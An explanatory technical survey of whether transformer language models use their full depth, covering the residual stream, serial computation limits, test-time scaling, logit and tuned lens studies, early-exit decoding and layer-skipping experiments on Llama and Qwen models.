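# Whether transformers use their full depth, and how inference compute affects accuracy on harder problems

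## How a transformer spends computation on layers and tokens

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are mostly whole words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

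A transformer uses the same stack of layers to produce each token. An 80-layer model applies all 80 layers to complete the phrase "the capital of France is", and does the same at the key step of a difficult proof. This seems wasteful for the phrase and may be too little for the proof. Researchers have therefore asked how much of the stack a model uses, and what it can do when a problem needs more layers than it has.

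### Inside one forward pass

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the layers then revise the vector at each position in the text. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings information to a position from that position and the ones before it, while the feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). If a text mentions Michael in its first line and ends with a question about him, only attention can carry information from that mention to the question.

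Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l. The two additions happen in order, so the feed-forward sublayer works on a vector that attention has already changed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) writes the update as two lines for this reason. It also includes a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer. The running vector is called the *residual stream* because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the last position into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. One run through all these steps is a *forward pass*.

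Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. Researchers can therefore measure a layer's contribution by subtracting the vector before it from the vector after it. They can also apply the final output step to the vector from an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

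A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, which limits how long a chain of reasoning can fit into one pass. Suppose a story says that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must work out how Elizabeth is related to Michael. If layer 30 produces an intermediate result, only later layers can use it in that pass. When each step takes a layer and needs the result of the previous step, an 80-layer model can do at most 80 steps in one pass. However, a single layer can do thousands of unrelated comparisons at once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the transformer as doing vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation.

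A layer is admittedly a rough unit for a "step". Even adding up n numbers takes about log2(n) rounds if each operation can combine only two of them, so a single layer contains many small operations in sequence. Counting these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrive at an upper limit of 11,662 sequential operations for one pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 4,490 for the much smaller 1B version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a wider range of elementary operations and estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

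L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

with L the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text in tokens, each logarithm rounded up. For 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens this comes to 80 × 86, or 6,880. The absolute figure depends on the counting rules. But Sheffield and colleagues find that depth tracks the number of layers closely across open models, with a few exceptions, so the layer count is a serviceable measure.

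### From one token to the next

After the model picks a token, it feeds that token into the first layer at the next position and runs another pass through all the layers. Once the text contains the words "Elizabeth is Michael's daughter", the model no longer has to derive that relation and can use the next pass to work out what follows from it.

In a model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10^11, operations. This estimate leaves out the part of attention that takes more computation as the text gets longer, and it assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models do not. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations and allows up to 80 × 1,000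 = 80,000 layer steps in sequence.

The same number of operations can buy very different depths:

| What the model does | Operations | Longest possible chain of layer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one token | 1.4 × 10^11 | 80 |
| Reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^14 | 80 |
| Writes ten separate answers of 100 tokens | 1.4 × 10^14 | 8,000 |
| Writes one answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^14 | 80,000 |

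A transformer can process a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, so reading the prompt takes few sequential steps. Generating text takes more because the model must finish one pass through its layers to produce a token before it can process that token in the next pass.

The figure of 80,000 is an upper limit, and a real model will stay well below it because only two things carry over from one pass to the next. The first is the chosen token, which carries at most log2 |V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*). With 128,000 entries that is about 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chose the token holds thousands of numbers. The second is the KV cache, which stores attention states from earlier positions. It holds far more information than the token, but Wang and colleagues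 call its contents "depth-frozen" because only the layers above 40 can read a state that layer 40 produced, whether at the next token or 900 tokens later. A half-finished computation picked up from that state therefore has at most 40 layers left to run. A result has to pass through a written token before it can go through all 80 layers again.

A chain of 80,000 steps would therefore need 999 such handovers in a row, all of them useful. But ordinary prose contains many words, such as "the" and "of", that carry almost no information forward.

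Looped transformers are now an exception. They apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so their depth can exceed the number of layers they store. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. The change in depth may be modest. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

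Latent feedback widens the single-token channel by feeding the top layer's vector into the input of the next position. Wang and colleagues and *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) both use this design. The limit of layers times tokens during generation doesn't change, but much more information can pass from the top layer to the next position. The 1-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained this way matched or nearly matched standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Training needs extra passes, which use more compute, but the result suggests that ordinary models are limited by sending only a single token from the top layer back to the input.

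### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Looping and feedback are still uncommon. Sheffield and colleagues find that serial depth in open models has grown only slowly in recent years, and that developers have added sequential computation by having models write more. A model's *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer), to write a long chain of thought.

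*Test-time compute* is the computation spent on answering a query, as opposed to training. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines test-time scaling as giving a model more resources at inference without modifying its weights. There are two basic ways to do this. *Sequential scaling* makes one chain of thought longer, so that later computation builds on earlier computation. *Parallel scaling* runs many separate attempts and selects among the answers. Many systems combine the two.

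*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives simple demonstrations of sequential and parallel inference compute. In the sequential case, when a model was about to stop thinking, the marker that ends the reasoning was blocked and the word "Wait" was appended, up to six times, to push the model to continue from what it had already written. In the parallel case, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer among 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 attempts was used as the result.

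A longer chain can hold more dependent steps, as the table above shows. Running more separate attempts doesn't make any single attempt deeper, because none builds on another's work, but it raises the chance that at least one is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The system still has to identify the right answer among the wrong ones, and a majority vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

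### What makes a problem harder

Studies of depth and of test-time compute all compare easy problems with hard ones, but they define "hard" differently, which accounts for some of the apparent conflict between them.

A problem can be harder because it takes *more dependent steps*. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) use family stories like the one about Michael and Elizabeth. They set the difficulty by the number of hops, which are the relations the model must combine to reach the answer. Their main tests run from 2 to 10 hops. The answer is always a single token, so the model must do the whole computation in one forward pass.

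Hops are easy to count, but the count reflects the obvious way to solve a problem, and the model may use a different one. For example, a chain of eight relations can in principle be combined in pairs, and the results paired again, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Other problems resist such shortcuts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem inherently serial when each step depends on the outcome of the one before and no method can skip steps without losing correctness. It conjectures that mathematical question answering is one such problem. The claim concerns the worst case, so a parallel method might still solve most instances that people encounter.

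A problem can also be hard because the model has a *lower success rate* on it. This definition suits work on test-time compute because the success rate determines how many attempts the model is likely to need. At a success rate of 1 percent, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer, and at 0.1 percent it needs 693. As a result, once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more compute, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes. But a success rate depends on both the problem and the model, and it can't be used to tell why the model fails. The problem may be long, or it may require a fact that the model never learned.

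The remaining meaning of difficulty applies to single tokens. A *less predictable next token* is one for which the model spreads its probability over many candidates. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word. After "my favourite food is", it is spread over dozens, although there is nothing to work out. Studies that track predictions layer by layer can easily pick up this kind of difficulty, since a prediction with many similarly likely candidates has more opportunity to change from layer to layer.

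The number of dependent steps a problem takes is often a poor guide to how likely models are to get it wrong. Most models will get the birthplace of an obscure poet wrong, although recalling it takes only one step. Adding thirty single-digit numbers takes thirty dependent steps, but models rarely make mistakes when the running total is written out. So even if layer use does not change with one kind of difficulty, it may change with others. Csordás and colleagues tested two measures of difficulty, the number of hops in multi-hop factual questions and the difficulty levels assigned to problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems.

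### Three views

Csordás and colleagues argue that models underuse their depth, with later layers mainly refining a prediction that earlier layers have already formed. Work by Curth and colleagues gives some support to another view, that models use more layers when a problem has more steps. A third view is that reasoning models gain accuracy by writing more tokens, regardless of what happens within each forward pass.

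All three could be true of the same model, so the disagreements are narrower than they seem. A model might settle its predictions for most tokens in early layers, use more layers for a few, and still get most of its accuracy from the length of its answers.

If an 80-layer model's leading prediction at layer 50 is already its final one, the other 30 layers might be idle, or they might be doing work that doesn't show up in the leading prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, barely affected the computation for later tokens. But the late layers still mattered for the current token's probabilities, which suggests that they are not idle.

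Studies disagree about whether a problem's difficulty changes how a transformer uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues saw no such effect, while Curth and colleagues saw a limited one in ordinary pretrained models, using a different task and partly different measurements. Curth and colleagues' results also bear on whether training can put spare depth to use, because the effect became clearer after they trained models on the family stories and was strongest when the training did not have to preserve general language ability.

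Generating more tokens also helps only up to a point, and nobody has a general rule for where that point is. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) cites work in which accuracy first rises and then falls as the chain of thought grows, partly because errors accumulate. In its own experiments, longer reasoning gave worse results on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

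## Predictions that settle before the last layer

Most of the evidence that models finish some predictions early comes from the logit lens. Logits are the scores that the output step turns into probabilities. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens on GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 48 layers.

Let h be the vector after some intermediate layer, and R the sum of everything that the remaining layers will add to it. The model's real output and the logit lens differ only in R:

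final scores = W × norm(h + R)

logit lens scores = W × norm(h)

Here W is the matrix that gives each vocabulary entry a score, and norm is a rescaling that comes just before it.

In GPT-2, applying W to intermediate vectors mostly produces readable predictions, even though training only applies W to finished ones. When the text broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the prediction was "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and changed to "oregressive" at later ones. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this works. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the vector in the same coordinates from layer to layer.

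Some predictions settled very late, though. One test text included the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became its top prediction only in the very last layers, even though copying a word from the previous sentence looks easy.

### The settling layer

Suppose a ten-layer model is completing "The capital of France is", and the logit lens gives these (invented) readings:

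| Layer | Leading prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 6% |
| 2 | the | 7% |
| 3 | a | 8% |
| 4 | Paris | 15% |
| 5 | located | 17% |
| 6 | Paris | 31% |
| 7 | Paris | 52% |
| 8 | Paris | 80% |
| 9 | Paris | 93% |
| 10 | Paris | 88% |

"Paris" first becomes the leading prediction at layer 4, but "located" overtakes it at layer 5. "Paris" leads again from layer 6 through the last layer, so layer 6 is the *settling layer*, the earliest layer from which the leading prediction stays the same as the final one. A study that recorded the first layer at which the final answer leads would report layer 4 instead.

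Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, called the point where a prediction settles a saturation event. They used patterns in the feed-forward outputs to detect it, so that the model could stop there. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, then studied what the remaining layers do. They followed 60,000 tokens of news text through GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and found that the top candidates tend to settle in order of rank. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. They left out tokens that settled in the last 15 percent of layers, so the result describes only predictions that settled earlier.

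Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the pattern as a series of tasks, with the model fixing one rank before moving to the next. A simple classifier identified which rank the model was on from a layer's vector with 91 percent accuracy, against 20 percent by chance. But they found a similar order, up to the fourth candidate, in a GPT2-XL with random weights. The order may be partly statistical, because among many random scores the gap between the highest and the second highest tends to be wider than the gaps further down, so small later changes are less likely to swap the top two. Ordered locking is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to fix the ranks one at a time.

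Predictions seem to settle later in newer models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured the settling layer in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The study used only nine prompts, and the Llama model, which was trained only on next-token prediction, tended to fall into loops. One of its 2,048-token runs contained just 45 different tokens. Looping text is very easy to predict, so Llama's low share is probably due more to the loops than to the model itself.

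### The tuned lens

Hu used the plain logit lens, which works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens's top prediction for BLOOM and OPT-125M was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Even when its predictions look sensible, they can be skewed towards certain tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities under the lens differed from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

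The logit lens sets R to zero, but the later layers may add much the same thing to every vector, and W expects to find it there. The vector's coordinates can also drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore gave each layer a small correction of its own:

tuned lens scores = W × norm(A × h + b)

The constant vector b approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens was far less biased than the uncorrected lens and made better predictions at every depth.

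### Early guesses

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to study what happens before a prediction settles (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, October 2025, revised March 2026). They gave four open models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted each layer's top prediction by how common the token is.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80 percent of these early predictions. The first layer rarely predicted a token outside the thousand most frequent, and when it did, later layers almost always changed the prediction.

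The first layers have gathered little context, so their safest prediction is a common word. Later layers replace it with a word that fits the context. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine".

Another possible explanation is that the guesses come from the tuned lens and not the model. If an early vector holds almost no information about the next token, the lens predicts best by outputting each token's overall frequency, which b can supply by itself. The plain logit lens instead ranks uncommon tokens highest in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the plain lens failing to decode those layers, which is plausible because a garbled output would usually put one of the tens of thousands of uncommon tokens first.

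They also checked the tuned lens. It gave frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that had learned only those averages would pass this test too. In a better check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This result covers only one token, but it makes it less likely that the early predictions of frequent tokens are purely an artefact of the lens's training.

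Whichever explanation is right, a prediction can settle very early by coincidence. If the lens shows "the" by default and the next word happens to be "the", the prediction counts as settled from layer 1, although no layer has computed it from the context.

### What a settled prediction proves

When a lens shows "Paris" at layer 6, the answer can be read from the vector at that point, but the model may not be using it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a leading token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens is correlational. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

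Lioubashevski and colleagues took the vector from a pass in which "artist" had just settled and inserted it into another pass that would also have settled on "artist", but much later. The second pass then settled right after the insertion. This is limited evidence that the settled word caused the change, because the swap carried over everything else in the vector too. Belrose and colleagues removed only the directions in the vector that mattered most to the tuned lens, and found that this also had an unusually large effect on the model's own output. So the tuned lens and the model use overlapping information, at least on average.

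The two lenses also tend to err in opposite directions. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. This would not change its output, but the logit lens would show nonsense until the last layer. A prediction that settles late under the logit lens may therefore have been present earlier in another format.

A tuned lens can show an answer too early because it is trained to match the model's final output. Suppose that at layer 20 the vector represents "capital" and "France", but the model doesn't retrieve "Paris" until layer 25. If a linear map can produce "Paris" from the layer 20 vector, the lens may learn that map and show "Paris" at layer 20, predicting the result of the later layers.

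Later layers can also make predictions slightly worse. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes models predicting sequences from an artificial random process, for which the ideal prediction is known exactly. In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the predictions read out with the tuned lens were closest to that ideal in the early to middle layers and moved slightly away from it in later layers. The paper suggests that the later layers apply expectations from ordinary text, which are useful for real language but wrong for the artificial process.

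Settling also concerns only which token is most likely, and that token's probability can still change. In the ten-layer example, the probability of "Paris" rises from 31 percent at layer 6 to 88 percent at layer 10. Stopping at layer 6 makes no difference if the system always picks the most likely token. If it samples from the probabilities, stopping there would raise the chance of producing a different token from 12 percent to 69 percent.

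Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can still improve after a model appears to have chosen an answer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for the layer at which the model's eventual answer makes its biggest jump in rank among the options. An answer can jump and later fall back, so this is not the settling layer defined above. Across four models, the jump came between 56 and 80 percent of the way through the stack, and accuracy before it was near the 25 percent expected from random choice. Between the jump and the last layer, accuracy on commonsense questions went from 87 to 86 percent in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but from 63 to 80 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, whose later layers were still correcting many answers. Each figure comes from only 100 questions.

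### Stopping early

If a prediction has settled by layer 24 of 32, the remaining eight layers seem to be wasted computation. *Early exit* is meant to avoid that waste. At certain layers, the system applies the output step and checks how confident the prediction is. If the confidence passes a threshold, the system outputs the token and skips the remaining layers.

In the ten-layer example, a confidence threshold of 90 percent stops the model at layer 9, three layers after the prediction settled. A threshold of 50 percent stops it at layer 7, and a threshold of 16 percent stops it at layer 5, where it incorrectly outputs "located". Confidence is only a proxy for whether the prediction has settled, because confirming that would require running the later layers.

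In 2022, Schuster and colleagues introduced CALM, the best-known early method for stopping before the last layer. Its measures of confidence include the output probabilities and how much the vector is still changing between layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues proposed stopping once their classifier indicates that the model has moved on to the second-ranked token, and they report a better balance of speed and quality than with those two measures.

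Skipping layers causes a problem for the tokens that come afterwards. Each layer's attention reads states that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. If one token stops at layer 24, layers 25 to 32 have stored nothing for it, and a later token that goes through all 32 layers will find gaps. *River-LLM* (2026) describes four common remedies:

- *Recomputing.* The system runs the skipped layers after all when a later token needs them. This is exact but gives back some of the saving.
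- *Copying.* The system treats the vector from the exit layer as the input to every skipped layer, and computes the missing states from that. This is cheap but approximate.
- *Restricting exits.* No token may go deeper than the ones before it, so there are never any gaps. But a hard token late in the text may then get too few layers.
- *Masking.* Deeper layers simply ignore the tokens that skipped them, and lose whatever those tokens had to contribute.

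*Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026), on models that control robots, shows that copying still requires some computation in each skipped layer. The layer must normalise the vector and compute its attention keys and values, although it can leave out attention itself and the feed-forward sublayer.

The share of computation saved is smaller than the share of tokens that exit early, because those tokens still pass through the earlier layers. For example, if 60 percent of tokens exit at layer 24 of 32, each of them skips 8 layers, or 25 percent, so the total saving is 0.6 × 25 = 15 percent of the layer computation.

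The confidence check offsets part of this saving. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matrix has 4,096 × 128,256 entries, about 525 million, while a layer has only about 218 million parameters. One check therefore takes about as much compute as 2.4 layers. Tokens that exit would have needed the output step anyway, but for the other 40 percent the check is extra work, which comes to about one layer per token when averaged over all tokens. Filling in the missing states by copying adds about another 0.2 layers. With a single check at layer 24, the saving falls from 15 to about 11 percent. Checking at every layer would use far more compute than it saved.

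Early exit also tends to damage the output of models not trained for it. *FlexEE* (2026) attributes this to intermediate layers that the output step can't decode well. The usual remedy is to attach the output step to several layers during training, so that each learns to predict the next token. *LayerSkip* (2024) trained models this way and then used the early layers only to draft tokens. The remaining layers checked each draft, so a wrong one wastes time but doesn't end up in the answer.

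On narrow tasks, early exit may work without such training. *RKSC* (2026) applies it when Qwen2.5-7B checks a candidate answer. The model stopped early on every check, at layer 18.4 of 28 on average. This result may not extend to ordinary writing, which can continue in thousands of ways, because a check has only a few possible outcomes.

### Early exit in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether early exit still suits recent models. They ran open models from 2023 to 2025 on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks, which covered science questions, school mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

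Their score combines how many layers an exit would skip with how closely the exit layer resembles the last one. For an exit at layer l of L, the skipped share is w = (L − l)/L. The resemblance s is the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The value for that layer is

A(l) = s^α × w^(1 − α)

where α sets how much each part counts. The model's score is the average of A(l) over all layers except the last.

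A fall from 0.52 to 0.46 is substantial because the score has a narrow range. Assuming both parts count equally and a cosine of zero becomes s = 0.5, a 32-layer model would score about 0.47 if its intermediate outputs had nothing in common with the final one, and about 0.67 if they matched it from the first layer on.

Wei and colleagues also estimated the most that early exit could save. They ran every layer, then chose the earliest one whose output was similar enough to the final output. No real system could do this, because it would need the final output in advance. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most 5 percentage points of accuracy.

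| Model | Score | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B, a saving of 0.18 percent means skipping one layer about once every 17 tokens. Even the best result in the table is less than half the 15 percent in the worked example.

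Early-exit scores do not decline steadily across developers, although Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is becoming less effective with each generation of models. The Llama models fit that conclusion fairly well, since versions 3 to 3.3 all score between 0.44 and 0.46, below Llama 2. But the Qwen scores rise from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, has the highest score overall.

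They also find that early exit suits some kinds of model better than others:

- *Large models*, especially those with more than 20 billion parameters. In most cases the score rises with size within a family.
- *Dense models*, which use all their parameters for every token. Qwen3-8B did better than a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters per token, and better than a state space model, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. This comparison rests on one model of each kind.
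- *Base models*, which have had no training after next-token prediction. In Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version came to resemble its final output later in the stack than the base version did.

GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with extensive later training, is an exception here too. Hu found the latest settling in this model, at a median of 87 percent of the way through the stack. These results conflict less than they appear to. Wei and colleagues found that the model's scores over the whole vocabulary resemble the final ones from early on, while the top few tokens, whose scores are close, keep changing order. Such a model will therefore appear to finish early when measured over the whole vocabulary, but late when measured only by its leading token.

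The same difference limits what we can conclude from the estimate of possible savings. A system that picks the most likely token needs only the leading prediction to be right, even if the other scores are far from final. Hu calculates that the layers above the average settling layer hold 7 to 24 percent of the parameters in the dense models, which is roughly the most a perfect exit rule could skip. The 24 percent figure comes from the looping Llama model. But even 7 percent is far more than Wei and colleagues could save in Llama 3 or Qwen3, so a better exit rule might save more than theirs did.

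Wei and colleagues think newer models use their layers more fully, and describe them as having less redundancy between layers. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that finishes its computation at layer 20 and keeps the result in a format that the output step can't decode until the end. The measurements can't distinguish these two cases because Wei and colleagues applied the output step directly to intermediate layers, as the plain logit lens does.

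In their results, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with LayerSkip scores 0.54, against 0.46 for the ordinary version, although both have the same number of layers. How early a prediction becomes readable therefore depends partly on whether the model was trained for early readability. To find out how much the later layers contribute, researchers have to skip or remove them and measure how much performance drops.

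## The view that later layers mainly refine an existing answer

Csordás and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They concluded that deep models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers, rather than using the extra layers to combine intermediate results into computations that a shallow model can't do. In their account, layers in the first half of the stack gather information and build on each other's results, while layers in the second half make small and largely separate adjustments to the probabilities of the current token. They consider this wasteful because most practical uses of a model depend only on its few most likely tokens, and the layers that fine-tune the whole distribution could have done more reasoning instead.

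### How much each layer adds

One of their measurements compares the length of the vector that a layer adds with the length of the vector it receives:

relative contribution = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

If a vector of length 100 enters a layer and the layer adds a vector of length 10, the layer's relative contribution is 0.1. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contribution stays relatively high through the first half of the layers, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is especially large for attention.

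Later layers' relative contributions would decline somewhat even in an untrained model. Every sublayer rescales its input before processing it, so all layers start out adding vectors of about the same length, while the running vector keeps growing. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier result to show that the running vector's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the vector added by layer 10 is about 1/√10, or 32 percent, as long as the running vector. The figure is 16 percent at layer 40 and 11 percent at layer 80. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers penalise large weights. This decline is gradual, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle of the model.

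The direction of each layer's contribution changes at about the same point. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the vector a layer adds and the vector it is added to. If the existing vector is (10, 0), adding (1, 0) strengthens what is there (cosine 1), adding (−1, 0) erases part of it (cosine −1), and adding (0, 1) writes something new (cosine 0). In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle. They take this to mean that the model stops erasing information there and starts strengthening the features it already has.

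But the cosine can hide new information, as they acknowledge. A layer that adds (−1, 1) to the vector above erases one feature and writes another, but its cosine of −0.71 reflects only the erasure. The same problem affects the second half of the stack, where a layer that adds (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 and seems to strengthen old features, although it also writes a new one.

### Skipping a layer

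To see which layers depend on each other, Csordás and colleagues ran a text through the model and recorded what every layer added. They then ran the same text again with one layer skipped, so that the next layer received the skipped layer's input unchanged. For each later layer they computed

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the layer added in the normal run and c′ is what it added in the run with the skip. A value of 0 means that the layer carried on as before. They kept the largest value over all tokens and texts, because a deep computation might need some of the late layers only rarely.

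Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. They also tried skipping a layer only up to a certain token and measuring the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They infer that these second-half layers don't compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

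The architecture partly explains why later layers have less influence on subsequent computation. In an 80-layer model, later tokens can read a result from layer 10 in seventy layers, but a result from layer 70 in only ten. Later layers also make small contributions. If a layer's output is only 5 percent as long as the vector it is added to, skipping that layer changes the next layer's input by only about 5 percent. The findings of weak influence and small contributions therefore partly overlap, and they are not independent evidence that later layers mainly refine an existing answer.

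A more serious limitation is that both runs used the same text. Even if skipping a layer would have led the model to pick a different token, the next position still received the original one. In normal use, a late layer can greatly affect the rest of an answer through the tokens it helps choose, and this experiment doesn't measure that effect.

The late layers do affect the choice of token. Skipping one changed the current token's probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. Csordás and colleagues call these layers' computations "important, but independent", meaning that the late layers contribute to the prediction without building much on one another.

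Most of these results rest on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The small sample matters less for the late layers because taking the maximum would have revealed even a single token that relied on them heavily. But ten easy problems would probably miss a computation that the model needs in only one problem out of a hundred. Taking the maximum can also make a layer look important because of one unusual token, which weakens the comparison between early and late layers.

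The pattern was much the same in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and weaker in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. Qwen 3 32B, however, seemed to use all of its 64 layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens, and the model only began to combine that information at around layer 40. This doesn't fit the description of a model that builds its answer in the first half and refines it in the second, although the late layers still had little effect on future tokens.

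### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also tested directly whether a deeper model performs new computations. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one for each pairing of a layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with a layer in Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Each map predicted the large model's vector at its layer from the small model's vector at the paired layer. If the large model used its extra layers for new computations, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. If it performed the same computations in smaller steps, each of its layers should match the small model's layer at the same relative depth.

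Layers matched best when they were at about the same relative depth in the two models. For example, layer 24 of 48 in the large model best matched roughly layer 14 of 28 in the small one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is probably a "stretched out" version of the small one.

The diagonal is suggestive, but some version of it was likely anyway, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. Their first layers should therefore resemble each other, and so should their last. The large model could do something extra in its middle layers and still produce this pattern. The remaining prediction error is more informative, because it reflects what the small model's vectors lack. However, the two models also differ in width (1,536 numbers per vector in the small model and 5,120 in the large one), so a linear map would leave some error even if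 depth made no difference. Csordás and colleagues also caution that they tested only one pair of models, since training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

One objection is that deeper models do better. Csordás and colleagues show this themselves, using 132 open base models from a public leaderboard. Depth was a highly significant predictor of performance (p < 0.0001) in a regression that also included the length of the vectors and the width of the feed-forward sublayers, and it remained so when they allowed for differences between model families.

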